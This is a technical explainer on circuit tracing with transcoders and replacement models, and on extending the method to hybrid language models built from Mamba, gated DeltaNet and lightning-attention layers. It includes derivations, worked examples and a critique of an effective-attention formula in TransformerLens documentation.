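# Replacement models for hybrid state-space and linear-attention language models

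## What is a replacement model, and what do hybrid language models change?

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining why a language model produced a particular piece of text. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's internal computation in terms people can follow. Researchers replace parts of the model with substitutes whose units are easier to interpret, then graph how those units influenced one another on a single prompt. They developed the technique for transformers, in which softmax attention passes information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Since 2024, several developers have released hybrid language models, which replace most of the attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer carries a fixed-size summary from token to token instead of comparing each token directly with the ones before it. Whether circuit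 tracing works on hybrids depends on which properties of attention it relies on.

### The residual stream and the transcoder

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write as

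$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $l$ numbers the layer, $t$ the token and $h$ the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention sublayer. The running vector $x$ goes by the name of residual stream. Because everything enters it by addition, one can split it at any depth into the contributions of all the earlier sublayers.

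MLPs make this bookkeeping hard because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give more readable units, called features, by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. But an SAE doesn't describe the computation that produced the activation. Finding how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it still requires going through the MLP itself, and the answer changes with every input.

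A transcoder takes the MLP's place. It is a much wider network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of its units active at a time:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $x$ is what enters the MLP, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $z(x)$ holds one activation per feature. A feature's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) determines how strongly the feature responds to $x$. Its decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) is what the feature contributes to the output, in proportion to that response. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

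$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

in which the first term measures the mismatch with the real MLP and the second, with a weight $\lambda_1$ that the experimenter sets, penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on any given token.

With transcoders in place, the direct effect of an early feature $i$ on a later feature $i'$ at the same token is the product of the activation $z_i$, which depends on the prompt, and the dot product of $i$'s decoder vector with the encoder vector of $i'$. The dot product is fixed after training, so it describes the connection for all inputs. The same method can relate a feature to the token vocabulary. Using only the weights, Dunefsky and colleagues found that one feature in GPT2-small responds most to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames. They trained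 transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features were rated interpretable, so transcoders seem to provide the more useful structure without making features harder to interpret.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, substituted transcoders for all the MLPs of a model at once. The result is a replacement model, in which the attention layers run as before and transcoder features do the work of the MLPs. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, built such models for a small 18-layer transformer and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It used a cross-layer variant of the transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

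$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero if it is below.

Cross-layer features shorten the explanation. In a graph built with ordinary per-layer transcoders for an analogy about capital cities, one path ran through seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph had only features at layer 1 instead. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model no longer has the causal structure of the original. If the original model builds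 up its answer through Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers, the shorter graph does not show this.

Errors in a replacement model also accumulate, since each layer's slightly wrong output becomes input to the next. The team therefore explains a particular output with a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. This model fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds back the transcoder's error (the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction) at every token and layer. All activations and outputs then match the original exactly, but this match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

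The attribution graph depicts this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt at the model's input), the errors, and the logits (the raw scores of candidate next tokens). An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of all the linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. For example, features for "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the right position, which in turn feed the output.

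Full graphs have millions of edges even for short prompts. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, typically removing 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Error nodes send edges to other nodes but receive none, so a path traced back to an error node ends there with nothing to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not find where the refusal originated.

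### Why frozen attention makes the effects linear

The edge weights add up only because the local replacement model has no nonlinear step between one feature and the next. In a transformer, attention is the main thing that stands in the way. The output of one attention head at token $t$ is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\big(q_t^{\top} k_s / \sqrt{d_k}\big)$$

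The vector $x_s$ is the residual stream at an earlier token $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The attention weight $A_{ts}$ sets how much token $t$ takes from token $s$. The head computes a query vector $q_t$ from token $t$ and a key vector $k_s$ from token $s$, both of length $d_k$, and matches them. Softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one.

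A feature at token $s$ can thus affect token $t$ by two routes. It alters the content $x_s$ that the head copies, and it alters the key, hence the weight $A_{ts}$, and with it the weights of all the other tokens, because the total has to stay at one. The route through the weights involves an exponential and a division. Holding $A_{ts}$ at its observed value removes that route, and what remains is a sum with constant coefficients. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used this form for tracing features through attention heads. Through one head, feature $i$ at token $s$ contributes

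$$A_{ts}\; z_i\; \big(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\big)^{\!\top} W_{OV}\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$$

to feature $i'$ at token $t$, where $f_{\text{dec}}$ and $f_{\text{enc}}$ are the decoder and encoder vectors. Suppose the attention weight is 0.7, the activation 2 and the product of vectors and matrix 1.5. The contribution is 2.1, and doubling the activation doubles it to 4.2, whatever the other features do.

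The replacement model also fixes the divisor used in normalisation. Before each sublayer, the language model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, which is a nonlinear operation. Fixing the divisor turns this into multiplication by a constant. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, so a feature's value before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

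Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it omits the interesting step, in which the head selects "Sally" because "Aunt" preceded it, since that step happens inside the attention weights. They report many prompts on which this gap makes the graph essentially useless.

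### How faithful were the 2025 transcoders?

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. The test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The same transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

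A replacement model can match the original's outputs while computing them differently, so the team also intervened on features and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first. When the researchers made the same perturbation in the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy compounded over further layers, with errors in the size of the effects growing faster than errors in their direction. The suspected cause is the frozen normalisation. An edge between nearby layers is therefore a fairly reliable hypothesis, but claims about effects many layers downstream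 need separate tests. These results are for pure transformers, and a replacement model for a hybrid would start from this level of accuracy at best.

### Four recurrent layers in one notation

Softmax attention requires a lot of computation and memory on long texts. The model compares every token with every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length, and during generation it has to store a key and a value for each past token. *Mamba* (2023), the paper behind the best-known family of recurrent language models, frames this as a compression problem. Attention is effective but slow because it does not compress the context at all. A recurrent model is fast because it compresses the context into a state, but its performance depends on what that state retains.

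On long texts, a recurrent layer needs far less memory than a softmax layer. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes MiniMax's 456-billion-parameter hybrid, whose attention modules each have 64 heads of dimension 128. The state of one recurrent layer is therefore 64 matrices of 128 by 128, or about a million numbers, regardless of text length. A softmax layer in the same model stores 2,048 numbers per token, because groups of eight heads share their keys and values. It stores more than the recurrent layer after 512 tokens, and about two billion numbers at one million tokens, the longest context used in training.

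Papers on recurrent layers use several notations. The one below follows Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. Each head keeps a matrix $S_t$, the recurrent state, with $d_k$ rows and $d_v$ columns. From the current token the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. In plain linear attention, the common ancestor of these designs, the update and the readout are

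$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The write $k_t v_t^{\top}$ is an outer product, a matrix that stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$, and $o_t$ is the head's output. If $k_t$ has length one, a query equal to it retrieves $v_t$, and a query perpendicular to it retrieves none of $v_t$. A state can hold only as many mutually perpendicular keys as it has rows. Beyond that number, the stored values interfere with one another, which *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) describes as memory collision. The four layers share this readout but differ in how they forget stored values.

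**Lightning attention**, the recurrent layer of MiniMax-01, shrinks the whole state by a constant factor before each write:

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Sources describe the decay $\lambda$ differently. *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024) gives the algorithm with a constant decay rate and treats the undecayed version as the case $\lambda = 1$. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025) lists TNL, a language model with lightning attention, among the designs whose decay has a predetermined fixed value. A survey, *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (2025), also describes one fixed number per head but adds that it may be "learned or set by the model". The derivation in *MiniMax-01* has no decay, but it is simplified and also omits normalisation and gating. On balance, the evidence suggests that the designers set the value in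 advance. The choice hardly matters for tracing, because on all these accounts $\lambda$ is independent of the text and therefore constant in the finished model.

**Mamba-2** has the same form, with a decay that depends on the current token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ is one number between 0 and 1 per head. A value near 1 preserves the head's state, and a value near 0 clears it. The design comes from *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), which uses the vocabulary of state-space models (SSMs), a family of recurrent systems from control theory. The paper writes the key as $B_t$, the query as $C_t$ and the value as the input $x_t$. Each head typically has 64 or 128 value channels, which all share the same $\alpha_t$. This makes the layer slightly less expressive than the original Mamba's, but it runs two to eight times as fast.

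**Mamba**, the older design, gives every value channel a small state and a decay of its own. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

$$S_t = \Lambda_t \odot S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda_t[\cdot, c] = \exp(\Delta_{t,c}\, a_c), \qquad v_{t,c} = \Delta_{t,c}\, x_{t,c}$$

The matrix $\Lambda_t$ has the same shape as the state, and its column $c$ holds the decays for channel $c$. The vector $a_c$ consists of negative numbers that the model learns in training and that do not vary with the text. The step size $\Delta_{t,c}$ is a positive number that the layer computes afresh at each token. It sets forgetting and writing together: a large step wipes the channel and stores the current input $x_{t,c}$ strongly, and a small step leaves the channel almost untouched. In the simplest case, with one state number per channel, *Mamba* shows that the rule reduces to

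$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

which is the gate of a classical recurrent network, with $h_t$ the stored number and $g_t$ a gate between 0 and 1. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba has 5,120 channels per layer with 16 state numbers each.

**Gated DeltaNet** adds a correction to the decay:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\big)^{\top}$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ has the same role as in Mamba-2. The write strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer also computes from the token, controls the delta rule, which removes what the state stores under the current key before adding the new value. The term $\alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t$ is what the decayed state returns for the current key. Collecting the terms in $S_{t-1}$ shows that the update multiplies the old state by $\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.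 If a key of length one occurs twice, first with the value $v_1$ and immediately afterwards with $v_2$, a later query for that key returns $\alpha v_1 + v_2$ in Mamba-2. In gated DeltaNet, it returns $v_2$ alone when $\beta_t = 1$, and half of the new value plus half of the decayed old content when $\beta_t = 0.5$.

The correction affects what the state retains. Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models and hid a passkey in 8,000 tokens of text. Mamba-2 recovered it in 30.4% of cases and gated DeltaNet in 91.8%. DeltaNet, which has the delta rule without the decay, reached 98.8%, so the decay did not help on this task. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, the rates fell to 4.6% for Mamba-2, 27.6% for gated DeltaNet and 22.4% for DeltaNet, even though the text was only 4,000 tokens long.

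Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot AI, refines gated DeltaNet by letting each row of the state decay at its own rate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a simplified layer of this kind, without the delta rule, whose decay factors initially range from about 0.78 to 0.999. A write shrinks to 8% of its size within ten tokens at 0.78, but takes almost 700 tokens to halve at 0.999. An earlier version that started all rows at the fast-decaying end of this range could represent order but had no memory.

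In all four cases, a product of keys, queries and decays moves information from token to token, so there is no softmax pattern to freeze. In three of the four, the decay also changes with the text. Real layers add other nonlinear parts around the recurrence, such as activation functions and an output gate that multiplies $o_t$. The first step in working out which of these must be frozen, and whether that is enough, is to write the recurrence as a sum over past tokens.

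### How hybrids combine the layers

The retrieval results explain why developers keep some softmax attention. A softmax layer can attend to any token in its cache, including one that the recurrent layers have overwritten. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared pure and hybrid stacks at 350 million parameters and found that hybrids generally reached a lower loss but trained more slowly.

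The position of the MLPs matters for circuit tracing because the method's first step is to train transcoders on them. A pure Mamba model has no separate MLPs, so a transcoder in the usual sense has nothing to replace. *Mamba* merges the recurrent layer and the gated MLP of earlier designs into a single repeated block, with most of the parameters in the projections into and out of it. Most hybrids keep the token mixer and the MLP separate, as a transformer does. In MiniMax-01, every layer has a token mixer, either lightning or softmax attention, followed by an MLP. Jamba, a hybrid from AI21 Labs, uses Mamba as its token mixer and still places an MLP after it, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H has the MLPs as layers in their own right. Transcoders can therefore be trained, in principle, for all the models in the table below. Many of these models, including MiniMax-01, use a mixture of experts, in which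 a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs (two of 32 in MiniMax-01). This complicates the method because the router's choice also depends on the input.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layer | Recurrent and softmax layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | Mamba | 28 and 4 | 7:1 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | Lightning attention | 70 and 10 | 7:1 |
| Qwen3-Next (80B) | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 36 and 12 | 3:1 |
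| Qwen3.5 (397B) | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 45 and 15 | 3:1 |
| Granite 4.0-H (Small) | IBM | Mamba-2 | 36 and 4 | 9:1 |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | Nvidia | Mamba-2 | 24 and 4 | 6:1 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | 20 and 7 | about 3:1 |

Several of these developers have kept the design. Alibaba moved it from Qwen3-Next, a separate release, into Qwen3.5, its main model line. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models still combine Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. The Nano version has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, and the Super version has 40 and 8. Moonshot AI appears to have carried its recurrent layer into Kimi K3. The evidence is indirect and doesn't establish K3's ratio of layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* adopts a lower bound on the decay from K3, and only a layer with a decaying state would need one.

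MiniMax, by contrast, kept lightning attention for its next model, the subject of *MiniMax-M1* (2025), but returned to softmax attention in every layer with MiniMax-M2 in October 2025. The later Ling 2.5, from another Chinese developer, has seven lightning attention layers for each softmax layer, as MiniMax-01 did.

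## Does a recurrent layer become linear when its gates are frozen?

Freezing the gates does not make a recurrent layer linear, because the layer also multiplies queries, keys and values together, and it computes all three from the residual stream. In plain linear attention, which has no gates, doubling a token's input doubles its query, key and value, so the token's contribution to its own output grows eightfold. Freezing the queries and keys along with the gates makes the output of the recurrence exactly linear in the values. Freezing a transformer's attention pattern has the same effect, since it fixes where information moves and lets only the content vary. The recurrent case is harder because the values pass through several nonlinear steps that standard softmax attention doesn't have, and because the frozen weights hide more of the computation.

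### Writing the recurrence as a sum

Lightning attention, Mamba-2 and gated DeltaNet all update their state by a rule of the form

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The factor $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives. It is the constant $\lambda$ in lightning attention, the gate $\alpha_t$ in Mamba-2 and the matrix $\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})$ in gated DeltaNet. Lightning attention and Mamba-2 have no separate write strength, so for them $\beta_t = 1$. If the state starts empty, the first three steps give

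$$S_1 = \beta_1 k_1 v_1^{\top}$$

$$S_2 = A_2\,\beta_1 k_1 v_1^{\top} + \beta_2 k_2 v_2^{\top}$$

$$S_3 = A_3 A_2\,\beta_1 k_1 v_1^{\top} + A_3\,\beta_2 k_2 v_2^{\top} + \beta_3 k_3 v_3^{\top}$$

Each write picks up one factor for every token that comes after it. Reading the state with the query $q_t$ turns this into a weighted sum of values:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} M_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad M_{ts} = \beta_s\, q_t^{\top} \big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\big) k_s$$

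The number $M_{ts}$ is the token-to-token weight. It has the same role as the attention weight $A_{ts}$ of a softmax head. For gated DeltaNet it is

$$M_{ts} = \beta_s\, q_t^{\top} \Big[\prod_{j=s+1}^{t} \alpha_j \big(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^{\top}\big)\Big] k_s$$

with the factors for later tokens on the left. The order matters because erasing under one key and then another generally gives a different result from erasing in the opposite order. Yang and colleagues expand the delta rule in the same way, but their state is the transpose of this one, so their later factors stand on the right.

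The original Mamba needs a separate formula because each of its value channels decays at its own rate. For channel $c$, with $m$ running over the numbers in that channel's state,

$$o_{t,c} = \sum_{s \le t} M^{(c)}_{ts}\, x_{s,c}, \qquad M^{(c)}_{ts} = \Delta_{s,c} \sum_m q_t[m]\, \exp\!\Big(a_c[m] \sum_{j=s+1}^{t} \Delta_{j,c}\Big)\, k_s[m]$$

The exponential is the decay accumulated over the tokens in between. With $a_c[m] = -1$, ten steps of size 0.1 leave 37% of a write, and a single step of size 3 leaves 5%.

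*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derived this form and described Mamba as a variant of causal self-attention whose attention matrices are implicit. A Mamba layer has one such matrix for each of its thousands of channels, whereas a softmax layer has one per head. The paper used these matrices to adapt explanation methods made for transformers, mainly on image models. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) extended the approach to other gated recurrent models and included most of the parts around the recurrence in the matrix.

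### How the weights differ from softmax weights

| Layer | Weight of token $s$ at token $t$ | What affects it besides $q_t$ and $k_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | $\exp(q_t^{\top}k_s/\sqrt{d_k})$ divided by the total over all tokens up to $t$ | The keys of all other tokens up to $t$, through the total |
| Lightning attention | $\lambda^{t-s}\, q_t^{\top}k_s$ | Nothing else in the text |
| Mamba-2 | $\big(\prod_{j=s+1}^{t}\alpha_j\big)\, q_t^{\top}k_s$ | The gates of the tokens after $s$ |
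| Mamba | $M^{(c)}_{ts}$, one per channel | The step sizes of token $s$ and the tokens after it |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\beta_s\, q_t^{\top}\big[\prod_{j=s+1}^{t} \alpha_j(I-\beta_j k_jk_j^{\top})\big]k_s$ | The write strength of $s$, and the gates, write strengths and keys of the tokens after $s$ |

Recurrent weights can be negative and can have any sum, whereas softmax weights are positive and sum to one, because a recurrent layer doesn't apply a softmax to each row of the matrix. If all the values so far are the same vector $v$, a softmax head returns $v$ whatever its weights are. A recurrent head returns $v$ multiplied by the sum of its weights, which may be large, close to zero or negative. A recurrent weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the output came from that token.

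Circuit tracing can handle negative weights. Edges in a transformer's attribution graph can already be negative, since the product of decoder vector, head matrix and encoder vector can have either sign. Negative weights make heatmaps harder to read, though, because the contributions of two tokens with large weights of opposite sign may cancel.

The text between two tokens matters more for interpretation. In softmax attention, a third token affects the weight of token $s$ only through the normalizing sum, which rescales every weight equally, so the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on the query and their two keys. In a recurrent layer with text-dependent gates, the tokens after $s$ can alter this ratio, and the tokens before $s$ have no direct effect on the weight of $s$. Ali and colleagues conjecture that this dependence on the continuous history between two tokens may help Mamba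 use context more efficiently than attention does.

In Mamba-2, each intervening token contributes a separate number to the product. If two tokens have gates of 0.9 and 0.5, the earlier write keeps 45% of its size, and we can calculate how much of the loss each token caused. We can't do this in Gated DeltaNet, because the effect of one erasure depends on which directions the others have already removed.

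### Freezing the rest of the value path

In a standard softmax head, the content of token $s$ goes through two fixed matrices and one weighted sum. This path is linear once the normalisation before the layer is frozen. Mamba and gated DeltaNet add several steps. A linear projection produces the raw value, a short convolution mixes it with the raw values of a few preceding tokens, and the result goes through a SiLU activation function. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies the output by a gate and projects it back into the residual stream. Gated DeltaNet also normalises the output before applying the gate.

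The idea of holding such parts constant is older than circuit tracing. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers that treated softmax and layer normalisation as constants, so that attribution passed only through the values. Extending this to a recurrent layer requires one rule for each nonlinear step.

**The convolution** needs no rule because it is already linear, with weights fixed after training. It mixes content from a token's immediate neighbours into the value the layer writes at that token, so a feature can reach a later token through several writes.

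**SiLU** multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\text{SiLU}(y) = y\,\sigma(y), \qquad \sigma(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

Holding $\sigma(y)$ at its observed value turns SiLU into multiplication by a constant. Suppose $y = 2$ and two features supply 1.5 and 0.5 of it. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, their contributions are 1.32 and 0.44, which sum to the true output of 1.76. Using SiLU's slope at $y = 2$ instead would give a factor of 1.09, and the contributions would sum to 2.18. Fixing the sigmoid is therefore the right choice for a graph whose edges must sum to the observed activation.

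The frozen factor is less reliable for predicting the effect of an intervention. Switching off the larger feature leaves $y = 0.5$, for which the frozen rule predicts 0.44 and the real function gives 0.31. The rule can also get the direction of change wrong when $y$ is below about $-1.28$, where SiLU falls as $y$ rises. For example, a small increase from $y = -2$ makes the output more negative, but the frozen factor predicts a less negative output.

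Gated DeltaNet applies **normalisation** in three places. It normalises the residual stream before the layer, and the divisor is fixed as in a transformer. It scales queries and keys to length one, which needs no separate rule because the queries and keys are themselves frozen. It also divides the recurrence's output $o_t$ by its root mean square, and this divisor is fixed too.

This last divisor restores some of the competition between tokens that recurrent weights otherwise lack. Suppose a head has two output channels, and one earlier token contributes $(3, 0)$ to its output while another contributes $(0, 4)$. The root mean square of the summed output is 3.54, so the first token's 3 becomes 0.85 after division. Without the second token, the divisor would be 2.12 and the 3 would become 1.41. Under the frozen rule, removing the second token would leave the first token's contribution at 0.85.

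**The output gate** is a vector that the layer computes from the current token and multiplies entry by entry with the output. Fixing this vector makes this multiplication linear, but also removes one way for features at token $t$ to block or let through information from the state.

Together these rules give an edge weight. Let $D_s$ be a diagonal matrix of the frozen sigmoid factors at token $s$, let $G_t$ combine the frozen output gate and divisor at token $t$, and let $C_\tau$ hold the convolution's weights for content from $\tau$ tokens back. Leaving aside the constant divisor on the residual stream, feature $i$ at token $s$ contributes

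$$z_i\,\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\big)^{\top} W_O\, G_t \Big[\sum_{\tau \ge 0} M_{t,\,s+\tau}\; D_{s+\tau}\, C_\tau \Big] W_V\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$$

to feature $i'$ at token $t$ through one head of gated DeltaNet. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ project into the values and out of the head, and the sum covers the few positions within reach of the convolution, up to token $t$. Removing the convolution and setting $D$ and $G$ to the identity recovers the formula for a softmax head, with $M_{ts}$ as the attention weight.

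The formula is linear in the activation $z_i$, as circuit tracing requires, and a stack of such layers is also linear because composing linear maps gives a linear map. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the local replacement model of a hybrid therefore has no nonlinear step between features. In a softmax head, the product of the two feature vectors and the head's matrix is the same for all prompts, and only the attention weight and the activation change. The recurrent layer lacks this separation because $D$ and $G$ sit between the fixed matrices and vary with the text, so the connection between two features through the head has no single strength that holds for every prompt.

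An experimenter can obtain the edges without calculating each $M_{ts}$. Ameisen and colleagues get theirs from a backward pass, which normally computes gradients in training, and use stop-gradient operations to treat the frozen quantities as constants. The same method should work for a recurrent layer. If the stop-gradients cover the queries, keys, gates, sigmoid factors and divisors, the gradient passes back through the state token by token and reaches each value with the correct weight.

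### A worked example of the erase factor

A two-token example shows what the delta rule does to the weights. The example uses a gated DeltaNet head with two-dimensional keys, no decay and full write strength, so $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.8, so they overlap considerably.

The second token erases whatever the state holds under $k_2$ before writing its own value. Its erase factor is

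$$I - k_2 k_2^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

and it turns the first token's stored key from $(1, 0)$ into $(0.36, -0.48)$. The weight of token 1 is the dot product of the query with this altered key:

| Query after both writes | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 1 without the erase factor | Weight of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, equal to $k_1$ | 0.36 | 1 | 0.8 |
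| $(0.8, 0.6)$, equal to $k_2$ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$, perpendicular to $k_1$ | −0.48 | 0 | 0.6 |

A query for the first key returns only 36% of the first value, because the second write removed the rest. A query for the second key returns the second value alone, which is the purpose of the delta rule. In the last row, the query is orthogonal to $k_1$, yet the first value enters the output with a negative weight. This happens because the second write erased along a direction at an angle to $k_1$, which left a trace of $v_1$ in a part of the state that held none before.

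Some versions of the layer allow stronger erasure. Yang and colleagues note that $\beta$ can range up to 2, which helps the layer track changing states. Hatamizadeh and colleagues support a similar option in Gated DeltaNet-2, but only for the erase gate. With an erase strength of 2 for the second token, the first query in the table would give token 1 a weight of −0.28, so the layer would return the stored value with its sign reversed even though the query matches the original key exactly.

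### A formula that leaves out the erase factor

The example exposes an error in published documentation. TransformerLens is an open-source library for inspecting the internals of language models, and it includes a function that computes an "effective attention" matrix for the gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. The documentation of April 2026, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module*, gives the weight as, in the notation used here,

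$$M_{ts} = \beta_s\, \big(q_t^{\top} k_s\big) \prod_{j=s+1}^{t} \alpha_j$$

This is the Mamba-2 weight with a write strength added. It includes the decay but omits the erase factor. For the two-token example, the formula gives the values in the third column of the table, 1 instead of 0.36 and 0.8 instead of 0. The recurrence printed above it in the documentation also omits the erase factor, although it is labeled the gated delta rule.

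The models themselves do erase. The documentation for Modular's *gated_delta*, a program that runs this layer for Qwen3.5, describes reading out the decayed state at the current key before the write, which is how the erasure starts. FlashInfer-Bench, a collection of reference definitions for such programs, explicitly shows that readout being subtracted from the new value. Like TransformerLens, the documentation for pymllm, a library for running language models, leaves the erase term out of Qwen3.5's recurrence.

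The TransformerLens documentation does warn that the function's matrix is approximate, but for a different reason. The function uses queries and keys from before they are normalised to length one, so the documentation says the result is most accurate when their lengths are roughly uniform. The gap in the example remains even though all the keys have length one.

The effect of the omission depends on the overlap between keys and the distance between tokens. If keys point in random directions in $d$ dimensions and every later token writes at full strength, the expected weight for a query equal to the original key is $(1 - 1/d)^n$ after $n$ further writes. In a head with 128 dimensions, this is 0.37 after 128 tokens and 0.02 after 500, before any decay. Without the erase factor, the formula gives 1 in both cases. Real keys are not random and write strengths are usually below one, so these numbers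 only indicate the scale of the problem. They suggest that the matrix overstates distant tokens in particular.

It is unclear whether the developers have corrected the formula since April. The TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, shows further work on hybrid models, including support for the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.5. Users can check their own copy by multiplying the effective attention by the values, which the library also records. If the effective attention is right, the product matches the recorded output of the recurrence, up to a constant scale on the queries.

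### What the frozen weights hide

With the correct weights, the output for the query $(1, 0)$ is $0.36\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2$. An attribution graph would have edges from the features behind $v_1$ and from those behind $v_2$. Token 2 also removed 64% of $v_1$, but no edge represents this because the removal is part of the coefficient 0.36, which is fixed in the graph.

The omission is clearest when token 2 writes nothing, so that $v_2 = 0$ and the output is $0.36\,v_1$. Deleting token 2, or changing its key to $(0, 1)$, would raise the output to $v_1$, but the graph shows no influence from token 2 because every edge from it through this head has weight zero. Decay can hide an influence in the same way. A token whose gate is close to zero clears the whole state, and if its write strength is also close to zero, it leaves no edge.

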